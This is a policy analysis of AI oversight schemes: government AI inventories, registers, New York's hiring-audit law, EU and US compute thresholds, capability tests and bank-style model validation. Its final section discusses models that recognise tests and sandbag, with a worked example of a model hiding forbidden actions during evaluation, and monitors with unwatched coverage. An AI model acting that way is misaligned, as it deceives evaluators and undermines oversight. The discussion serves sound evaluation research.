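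OMB told agencies to bring their high-impact AI uses into compliance by April 3, 2026, or end them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mixed response. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. Veterans Affairs described its safeguards for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. These actions are the best signs that a list can change what an agency does, although the reports of them come from the agencies themselves.

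Other agencies reclassified systems as no longer high-impact, which removed the duty to apply the safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Energy Department did it with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. These changes don't prove evasion, since an office assistant may well belong in the lower category, but the agencies that made the decisions also benefited from them.

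Homeland Security updated its AI inventory more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. Customs and Border Protection had removed the high-impact label from an identity tool for travellers and deleted the description of its safeguards, without giving a reason. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had moved a licence-plate tool, in use since September 2025, back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a tool from the safeguards. The agency also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use for a year before the inventory showed it as deployed.

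Journalists and campaigners could find these changes because both versions were public. A bank's inventory is confidential, so if a bank lowers a model's rating, only its staff and its examiners can notice.

### GAO's search for missing systems

GAO reported its first check of the lists in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Only five of the 20 agencies with AI uses had given complete information about each use. Two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

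That check mostly concerned entries already on the lists. To find missing entries, an auditor has to search elsewhere, as GAO did at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS had 126 uses on its internal list in June 2025, and 62 entries had at least one problem. More than a quarter did not state the expected benefit. GAO then read documents and interviewed officials, and found that the list lacked several contracted tools that help build criminal cases. It had earlier found that the list omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities.

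The gaps had ordinary causes. Officials responsible for contracted tools did not know the rules applied to them, and criminal investigators worried about revealing their methods. Procurement staff had not searched thousands of existing contract documents for AI. The IRS began reviewing the quality of each entry in 2024 but suspended the reviews in early 2025 after losing staff.

GAO also found that the IRS's list had a single entry for a tool with three uses. The IRS had developed the tool to select tax returns for research audits, but two other units now used it to choose whom to audit for suspected non-compliance. IRS officials saw no need for more entries because the goals were similar. GAO's view is more persuasive, since a selection method that works for research could still be unfair or inaccurate when used to decide which taxpayers to investigate.

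The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, and its February 2026 policy states the rules for contracted and sensitive tools. But GAO cannot fine an agency or order it to switch off a tool. The Small Business Administration published no list until March 2026, and its officials could not explain why, according to GAO's separate report on the agency, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agency had used a machine-learning tool against fraud since at least 2021, FedScoop noted. GAO made one recommendation, that the agency establish policies and procedures for reporting.

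GAO also depends on agencies' cooperation. When it audited how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) handled public data, four agencies gave incomplete information and two did not engage, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). Brookings points out that the federal AI inventory also does not cover AI deployed through DOGE.

Even a complete entry may do little to help readers judge an AI system. GAO found in February 2026 that Homeland Security's AI inventory had the required information, but the entries included little about how well the department's immigration tools performed, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

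### Public registers in Britain and the Netherlands

Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies should publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts directly with the public. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. By January 2025 the register held 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). Departments decide which of their tools qualify, and the standard sets no penalty for leaving one out.

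The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, after the benefits scandal, and left participation voluntary. The Netherlands Court of Audit then asked 70 government organisations what AI they had. Its report, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), counted 433 systems, only 5 percent of which were on the register. Many of the 433 were still experiments, so the registered share may be higher for systems that affect people. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used.

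### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to private employers as well as city agencies. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them for race and gender bias every year. The employer must also post the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.76. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum.

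*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched for audits and notices posted by 391 employers about five months after the law took effect, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Those numbers are low, but they don't give a compliance rate because outsiders can't tell which employers use a tool that the law covers. If a fifth of the employers did, 23 percent of those had posted an audit, but if four-fifths did, only 6 percent had.

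The law's definition adds to the difficulty. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses the score to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same tool. One weights the score at 40 percent and the interview and work experience at 30 percent each, so the law applies. The other weights all three equally, so the law does not apply, even though any bias in the tool is the same.

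Nearly all the posted audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a poor result also had good reason not to post it, since a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue. The highest fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. An employer that saw a 1 percent chance of paying the full year's fine would expect to lose less than $5,500.

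The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants could hardly complain about tools they didn't know existed. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Both teams were checking against the same law, so the difference must come from how they checked.

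Self-reporting is also a weakness in how New York oversees its use of AI. The city's list of algorithmic tools relies on agencies to report their own (City & State, 2026). An earlier state audit found that the motor vehicle department had exempted its facial recognition from review (Werner, 2025, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*).

### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act regulates AI by use, as well as setting a compute threshold for general-purpose models. Its high-risk list covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as loans. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, document it and enter it in an EU database.

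The company first decides whether its product is high-risk. It can treat a product in a listed area as exempt if, for example, the product only performs a narrow procedural task, but not if the product profiles people. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the company must record its reasons and register the exempted product too. This helps guard against the problem in New York, because officials can see which products companies have ruled out and ask why. National authorities can demand the documents, overrule the classification and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

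The database will mainly list products. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems, but private employers and banks do not have to. The database would therefore show that a hiring tool was on the market, but not that 3,000 companies relied on it.

None of this has been tried. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

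### Colorado's retreat from internal checks

Colorado passed a similar law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original required reasonable care, risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments for AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a narrower law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

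The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" such decisions. Companies must tell consumers beforehand that they use such a tool, explain an unfavourable result and offer a human review on request, according to Mondaq's *What to know about Colorado’s repeal and replacement of its landmark AI*. The law doesn't require internal risk management, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* suggests that companies consider keeping an inventory so that they know when to notify people. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the approach to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which gives Americans rights over their credit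 records.

The Michigan and Dutch cases give this approach some support, because the people accused knew they had done nothing wrong and objected long before officials admitted a problem. It should also help rejected job applicants, who often do not know that software assessed them. It works less well when people cannot recognise an error. A patient whose sepsis alert never sounded would have nothing to appeal, and an applicant who gets an explanation cannot tell from it whether the tool rejects women more often than men.

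### How the schemes differ from bank supervision

| Scheme | Who decides what is in scope | Who checks | What follows from an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank inventories | The bank | Internal auditors; examiners with standing access | Questions from examiners; formal action if the gap is unsafe or breaks a law |
| US federal inventory | Each agency | OMB collects the lists; GAO audits some | Usually a recommendation |
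| British register | Each public body | The government team that runs the standard; Parliament asks questions | Criticism |
| Dutch register | Each public body | The Court of Audit, occasionally | Criticism |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer | A city department, mostly after complaints | A fine, if the city finds out |
| EU database (not yet in force) | The company that sells the system | National authorities | A fine or an order to comply |
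| Colorado (from 2027) | The company | The attorney general | No register; a penalty for failing to notify consumers |

In every scheme, the organisation that uses or sells the system initially decides whether it is in scope. Banks do this too, so self-classification alone cannot explain the poor results elsewhere. But auditors and examiners look for models that a bank has missed, and in most of the other schemes nobody checks regularly for missing systems.

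### Whether a list can work without a resident supervisor

The largest US banks have examiners who work with them all year, while smaller banks get periodic visits. Resident supervisors are therefore not essential even in banking, and a team of about 20 did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The right to see internal records seems more important. GAO had no permanent team at the IRS, but it could read documents and question staff, and so it found that tools were missing. However, the audit took almost two years.

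An auditor with access can also estimate how many systems are missing. Suppose an agency lists 120 AI systems. The auditor searches its contracts and finds 40 systems, 30 of which are on the list. If the list contains the same share of all the agency's systems, it is 75 percent complete, so the agency has about 160 systems and about 40 are missing from the list. The number missing may be higher, because a tool that staff want to hide is likely to be absent from both the list and the contract records.

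Public bodies could also discourage omissions by having their finance offices refuse to pay for any AI tool without an inventory number, so a manager who wanted the tool would have to list it. This rule would have caught many of the contracted tools missing from the IRS inventory, with little extra work, because the invoices already pass through one office. It would not catch tools that staff built themselves, or AI features that a vendor added to software the agency already had.

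## What compute and capability thresholds catch and miss

New York City employers and US federal agencies could argue about whether a system mattered enough to count. A compute threshold leaves much less room for such arguments, but it can still select the wrong models.

### The thresholds in law

The European Union has two compute thresholds for general-purpose AI. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

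These duties began in August 2025, but enforcement started only on August 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Andrš argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that a developer that never releases a model may still have to comply.

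The EU figure creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the line, for example after an alert from a panel of scientists. But in 2026 the Commission gave low priority to the rules on when it would designate a model, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

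A US executive order in October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York then adopted the same compute threshold and added one for the developer's size. New York's law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

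| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ operations, plus the ability to generate text, images or video | Document the model; summarise the training data | In use |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | In force, with fines possible since August |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans and test results | Revoked |
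| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish information and report incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### How to count operations

For a language model, a common rule of thumb is

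C = 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of training operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that work on each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 consists of about two operations per parameter to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the estimate of the research group Epoch AI and is almost four times the EU threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

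A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at full speed for a week, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 such chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. In practice it would take more, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

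### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the most suitable measure for deciding which general-purpose models need closer scrutiny. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so a regulator can ask about security and testing before the model exists. Compute also roughly tracks ability. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute predict unseen text better, which tends to bring wider abilities. More capable models tend to attract more users, so their failures matter more.

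A compute threshold spares most small developers because training at this scale is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and reports that Anthropic suggested it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A company that used less compute to stay under the threshold would usually get a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler argue that crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results, not compute, should determine which safeguards a model needs. They also say that most requirements in AI law should not depend on compute at all, so systems like Michigan's fraud detector would fall under other rules.

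The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised the thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that the thresholds don't account for what people do with a model after training. Heim and Koessler replied that she had missed that laws use the thresholds mainly to trigger further scrutiny. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds include harmless models, since a test can clear those. It doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody is obliged to test it.

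### Dangerous models below the threshold

Better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover more models every year and still miss more of the models with the ability lawmakers had in mind.

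DeepSeek shows that a compute threshold can miss a model near the frontier. The company released R1, which it built on its V3 model, in January 2025. Around then, the gap between the best downloadable models and the best closed ones was at its smallest, according to *How far behind are open models?*. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ operations, and none of them is from DeepSeek.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, can widen this gap in coverage. If a developer uses a model with 400 billion parameters to write a trillion tokens of training text, generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²³ in all. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on that text takes another 1.8 × 10²³. The total is about a tenth of the EU threshold, even though the AI Act counts the operations used to generate training data. The small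 model will usually be weaker than the large one overall, but it may be just as good at the one task its developer cares about.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar improvements after the main training run can add as much ability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They still recommended counting only the main run, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute and many companies might fine-tune the same model. That advice is now out of date for reasoning models, whose developers use a lot of compute in this later stage. The EU counts both stages, which is better but adds work.

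People can also get more out of a finished model by using more computation each time they run it. The model can work on a problem for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. If it has a 5 percent chance of finding a working attack on a program in each independent attempt, it has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one in 50 attempts. The attacker can easily tell which attacks work by running them. Ansari suggests, with illustrative figures, that an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that makes repeated attempts. None of the EU, US and British schemes that Ansari compares counts computation at the time of use.

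A regulator can't simply add the computation used to run a model to its training total, because a popular model that answers a billion easy questions may use more than one that spends a month on a single attack. Computation per task would be a more sensible measure, but the company running the model would have to record it, and only users could see it once they had downloaded the model to their own computers.

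### Who can check the figure

Regulators mostly have to trust developers' own counts of the compute they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical check on reported compute in the EU, the United States or Britain. This is a serious weakness, because banks understated their risks when a lower figure reduced the capital they had to hold.

Outside estimates of training compute can expose only large errors. Many developers don't publish enough to calculate compute directly, and Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as highly precise. For some of the others, it infers compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴.

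Cloud companies could provide a better check. According to Ansari, they already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, and software can distinguish AI training from other work with about 95 percent accuracy when the customer isn't trying to hide it. But a customer could divide the work among several companies or use its own data centre. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that hidden computing capacity also gets harder to find as the amount needed for a dangerous model falls.

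### How many models cross each line

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ operations and two were above 10²⁶, according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast the total for the end of 2028 by projecting how much compute the world would have for AI and how developers would divide it among models.

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90 percent range |
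|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and 235 by 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those dates would give about 120 at the start of 2029, within Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

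The growth has led to calls for a higher EU threshold. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation but had not committed to doing so by April 2026, and that tens more models were likely to cross it within months.

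These numbers are small by banking standards, since one large bank might validate nearly as many models for a single stress test. Each of those validations takes about six weeks, and at that rate 165 AI models would take about 20 person-years. Testing a frontier model is much harder, so the true figure could be several times higher, but the count alone is not a good reason to raise the threshold. Raising it makes more sense if tests show that models just above it do little harm.

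Another option is a threshold that moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a compute figure, xAI's Grok-3 used the most, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A threshold at a tenth of that would cover six of the 25.

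A moving threshold would give regulators a steady workload, but it would measure how a model ranks against others rather than how dangerous it is. If the largest run grew fourfold in a year, a model just above the old threshold would fall well below the new one without becoming any safer. Developers would also struggle to plan, because a rival's training run could change their duties.

### Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

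Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks that use capability thresholds. Each company describes dangerous abilities, tests its models for them and commits to stronger safeguards if a model has one. One such ability is substantially helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The safeguards might include filters on the model's answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

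A capability threshold could catch a distilled model that a compute threshold misses, as long as someone tests the model. Testers can't have volunteers build a biological weapon to see how much a model helps, so they use substitutes such as exam questions, planning exercises and laboratory work with harmless materials, and then judge what the results imply about the real task. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed its capability threshold, but it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule this out. That was a cautious response to an inconclusive test, but each company decides for itself how much doubt justifies stronger safeguards.

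Small tests leave a lot of doubt. If a model fails all 30 tasks in a test, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Results also depend on how many attempts the test allows. A model that finds an attack in 5 percent of single attempts would look weak if allowed one attempt per task and dangerous if allowed 50. Results can also go out of date when someone gives the model better tools or instructions.

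Bommasani and colleagues consider capability tests promising but say experts have not settled which ones are trustworthy enough for policy. They suggest that testing by government institutes could provide some guidance and that outside auditors could help to harmonise standards. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat a capability test, but they need records of the hardware to check a compute figure.

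California's SB 53 uses both compute and capability thresholds. Compute and revenue determine which developers must publish a safety framework, and the framework must explain the capability thresholds the developer uses. Because the state doesn't set those capability thresholds, a developer could comply with the law while choosing a high threshold or an easy test, although critics could see what it had chosen.

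### Pre-release review in the United States

In 2026 the US government began to intervene before and shortly after the release of particular models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

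Lawfare described these events in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Calling the result a de facto licensing system seems fair, because a developer that has seen a rival lose its products for 19 days will hesitate to refuse a formally voluntary request.

A government that reviews models individually can respond to a danger that no threshold anticipated, and the Commerce Department showed that it could act quickly. But developers need to know what a model must do to pass review. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Banks that need approval for a market-risk model can at least read the requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations.

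The secrecy also makes the policy hard to evaluate. The withdrawal may have given the government time to find and fix a serious problem, or it may have delayed two useful products without any benefit. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what the reviewers tested, what they found and what Anthropic changed before July 1.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by regulating the companies that develop frontier AI. They suggest a threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research spending. Companies above it would have duties covering their research, security and internal use of AI as well as their finished products.

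Suppose a developer spends $1.5 billion a year and trains five models with 5 × 10²⁴ operations each. None of the models reaches the EU threshold, but a spending test would cover the company and therefore all five. It would also cover a distilled model, or a system whose ability comes from heavy computation during use, and nobody would have to argue over how to count the operations. The regulator could examine how the company handles risk before knowing which model will turn out to be dangerous.

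A spending test misses dangerous work at small companies. A firm with a $60 million budget could download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are publicly available, and fine-tune it to attack computer networks while staying far below a $1 billion spending threshold. Its own training would probably fall below any compute threshold too. A capability test might reveal the danger, but only if some other rule required the firm to run one.

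Bommasani and colleagues point out that a general measure of a company's size can cover a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI. Measuring spending on AI development avoids that problem. California's revenue test could cover the retailer only if it trained a frontier model, because the test applies only to developers that also meet the compute threshold.

The revenue test could miss a new company that raised $5 billion from investors and trained a frontier model before it had any sales. California would require the company to publish information about the model on release and report serious incidents, but not to publish a safety framework. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, the heavier duties could also reach a fast-growing developer late, much as an asset threshold delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. A test based on research spending would identify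 such a company sooner.

The table compares the options using the criteria that Bommasani and colleagues recommend: when the result is known, and whether outsiders can check it.

| Basis for selection | When the developer knows | How outsiders could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue or staff | Before training | Company accounts | Small companies with powerful models |
| Spending on AI development | Before training | Audited accounts, if they separate AI costs | Cheap changes to existing models |
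| Training compute | Roughly, before training | Data-centre and cloud records | Efficient or distilled models; computation in use |
| Capability tests | After training | Repeat the tests | Abilities the tests don't bring out |
| Number of users | After release | Sales and usage data | Unreleased models and many downloaded ones |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds to suit the law's purpose. Lawmakers who want to protect start-ups might use revenue or staff numbers. Those worried about misuse might use capability tests, and those worried about widespread disruption might use the number of people who depend on a model. The law should also let regulators change both the measure and its cutoff. Commenters on a draft of the California report disagreed about whether compute thresholds were worth keeping, but all accepted that the thresholds had significant flaws.

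### How soon others catch up

These ways of focusing on leading developers work only for a limited time, because other developers soon reach the same abilities. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability.

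Open models may be further behind the leading companies' models than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap across 17 benchmarks of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on tests they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to new tasks. These comparisons also leave out models that the leading companies haven't released.

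Even so, dangerous abilities have already spread. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who runs such a model privately can remove its safeguards, and no government can recall the copies the way the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models.

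Early testing is still useful because it gives a warning. If tests in January show that a closed model can turn security fixes into attacks, and open-weight models need six months to catch up, browser makers have until July to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it on users' computers. Hospitals and banks have the same six months to find out which of their systems update too slowly.

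## Whether bank-style validation and challenge work at AI developers

Such a warning is useful only if people can trust the test behind it, and AI developers mostly run the tests themselves or choose who does. Banks had a similar problem with their own models, so supervisors asked them for independent validation and for effective challenge, meaning informed criticism from people who can get a model changed. AI developers can use both methods, but validation gives weaker evidence about a frontier model than about a loan formula. Challenge has become more serious since August 2026, when outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic, although they cannot stop a release.

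### Judging a design that nobody fully understands

Validators of a loan formula first assess its conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of its design. They can ask why each missed payment adds 0.8 to the score and compare the answer with past loans. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and no validator could explain or defend any single one. No accepted theory explains why training on text produces a model that can also write software, or predicts what else it will learn to do.

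The 2011 guidance assumed that a bank could understand a model well enough to challenge it. Sharma (2026), in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, observes that the guidance offered little direction on how much explanation is enough for a complex model. Sharma, who manages model risk at Citigroup, would keep the old principles and refine the tools.

Some of those tools still work. Suppose a bank has a language model assess 200 loan applications twice, with the same facts worded differently, and 14 decisions change. The validators have learned that wording alone can change about 7 percent of decisions, which may be reason enough to reject this use. But they don't know why, so they can't predict which other irrelevant details might matter.

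Reviewers can also examine the developer's argument. Anthropic publishes risk reports that set out its case about the dangers of its models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, the risk that AI takes over the work of building AI and speeds it up. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

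This is close to what a good bank validator does, and METR didn't need a theory of how the model works to do it. But there is no agreement on what a sound argument must contain. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. An accountant can check a company's profit because accounting rules define profit, but no rule defines how much evidence a developer needs before it can call the risk of losing control of a model low.

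### Testing a model that may recognise the test

Outcomes analysis is often possible for everyday uses of a general-purpose model. A bank can have staff check a sample of the model's complaint summaries, and a software company can see whether the model's code runs. The worst outcomes are too rare to back-test, so developers use tests that imitate dangerous situations.

A frontier model may behave differently when someone is validating it, whereas a loan formula gives the same answer either way. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately did badly on tests they recognised, a behaviour called sandbagging. Cotra raises a related doubt about tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), because training may have taught the model only to score well on them.

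Suppose an AI model would take a forbidden action in 2 percent of real tasks, but it recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and takes no forbidden actions in those. In 1,000 tests it would take about two forbidden actions instead of 20, so the testers would estimate a rate of 0.2 percent. Running 100,000 tests would only make them more confident in the wrong figure, whereas more data made a bad value-at-risk model easier to detect.

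Access to a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can help. Suppose the model mentions the test in 600 of the 900 cases where it recognises one, and the testers discard those 600. The remaining 400 tests include two forbidden actions, a rate of 0.5 percent, which is closer to the true rate but still only a quarter of it. Participating companies supplied this raw reasoning for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with access to their most capable internal models.

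Mehta proposes a measure that gives a developer more credit for testing by independent people with good access:

CRTH = sum of (h × ι × α),

where CRTH stands for cumulative red-team hours, h is the number of hours each tester spends trying to make the model misbehave, ι is the tester's independence and α is the tester's access. Mehta's illustrative values for access run from 1.0 for full access to the model's internals down to 0.2 for ordinary use from outside. A fully independent team that spends 500 hours on a model would earn 500 hours' credit with full access but only 100 without it.

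The formula makes it harder for a company to advertise many hours of shallow testing. It still measures effort rather than what the testers learned, so a developer could accumulate hours testing attacks it already knew would fail. Mehta would discount repeated work for this reason, but nobody has yet calibrated the weights.

### Keeping up with updates and new uses

A bank decides when to change its loan formula and what to use it for, so it knows when to validate the formula again. Sharma points out that an AI system that adapts during use can change materially without formal redevelopment, which would normally trigger another validation. Sharma recommends adding continuous monitoring and controls on particular uses.

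A developer also can't list every purpose of a general-purpose model in advance. The OCC's framework lets a bank assess each use separately, but a developer with a billion users can't do that. It can instead choose events that trigger a new check, such as a new version, a new tool, or permission to spend money or change files.

The developer's own controls need validation too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments and on how staff respond to what they find. Suppose an automated monitor catches 95 percent of the dangerous actions in the activity it sees, but a fifth of all activity goes unwatched because one internal team never connected its systems. If dangerous actions are equally common everywhere, the company catches only 76 percent of them,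 though a test of the monitor alone would show 95 percent.

### Validating a vendor's model from outside

Most firms that use frontier models buy access to them and can't see the parameters or the training data. The 2011 advice to test a purchased model on the bank's own customers still applies to language models, but the firm has to repeat the tests more often.

Suppose a bank keeps 500 old complaint letters with correct summaries and runs the letters through its vendor's model after each update. The old version summarized 450 correctly and the new one 448, but a letter-by-letter comparison shows that 32 summaries have become wrong and 30 have become right. If most of those 32 letters came from customers who wrote in Spanish, the bank has a problem that the totals don't show. The bank should also ask the vendor for notice of changes and for the option to stay on the old version while it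 tests the new one.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* describes a harder case: a trading strategy that depends on a vendor's language model and keeps retraining itself. An update from the vendor could change the strategy's returns without setting off any existing alert, because no single component would have broken. The article proposes an alarm that tracks the covariance between costs and the agent's decisions, or how strongly the two move together.

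An agent might buy 100 shares when trading costs are $1 a share and 60 when they are $3, with both costs equally common. It buys 80 shares on average, and the covariance between cost and shares bought is −20. Six months later, it buys 90 and 70 shares at the same costs. The average is still 80, but the covariance is now −10 because the agent responds half as strongly to costs. The firm could detect this change without seeing inside the vendor's model.

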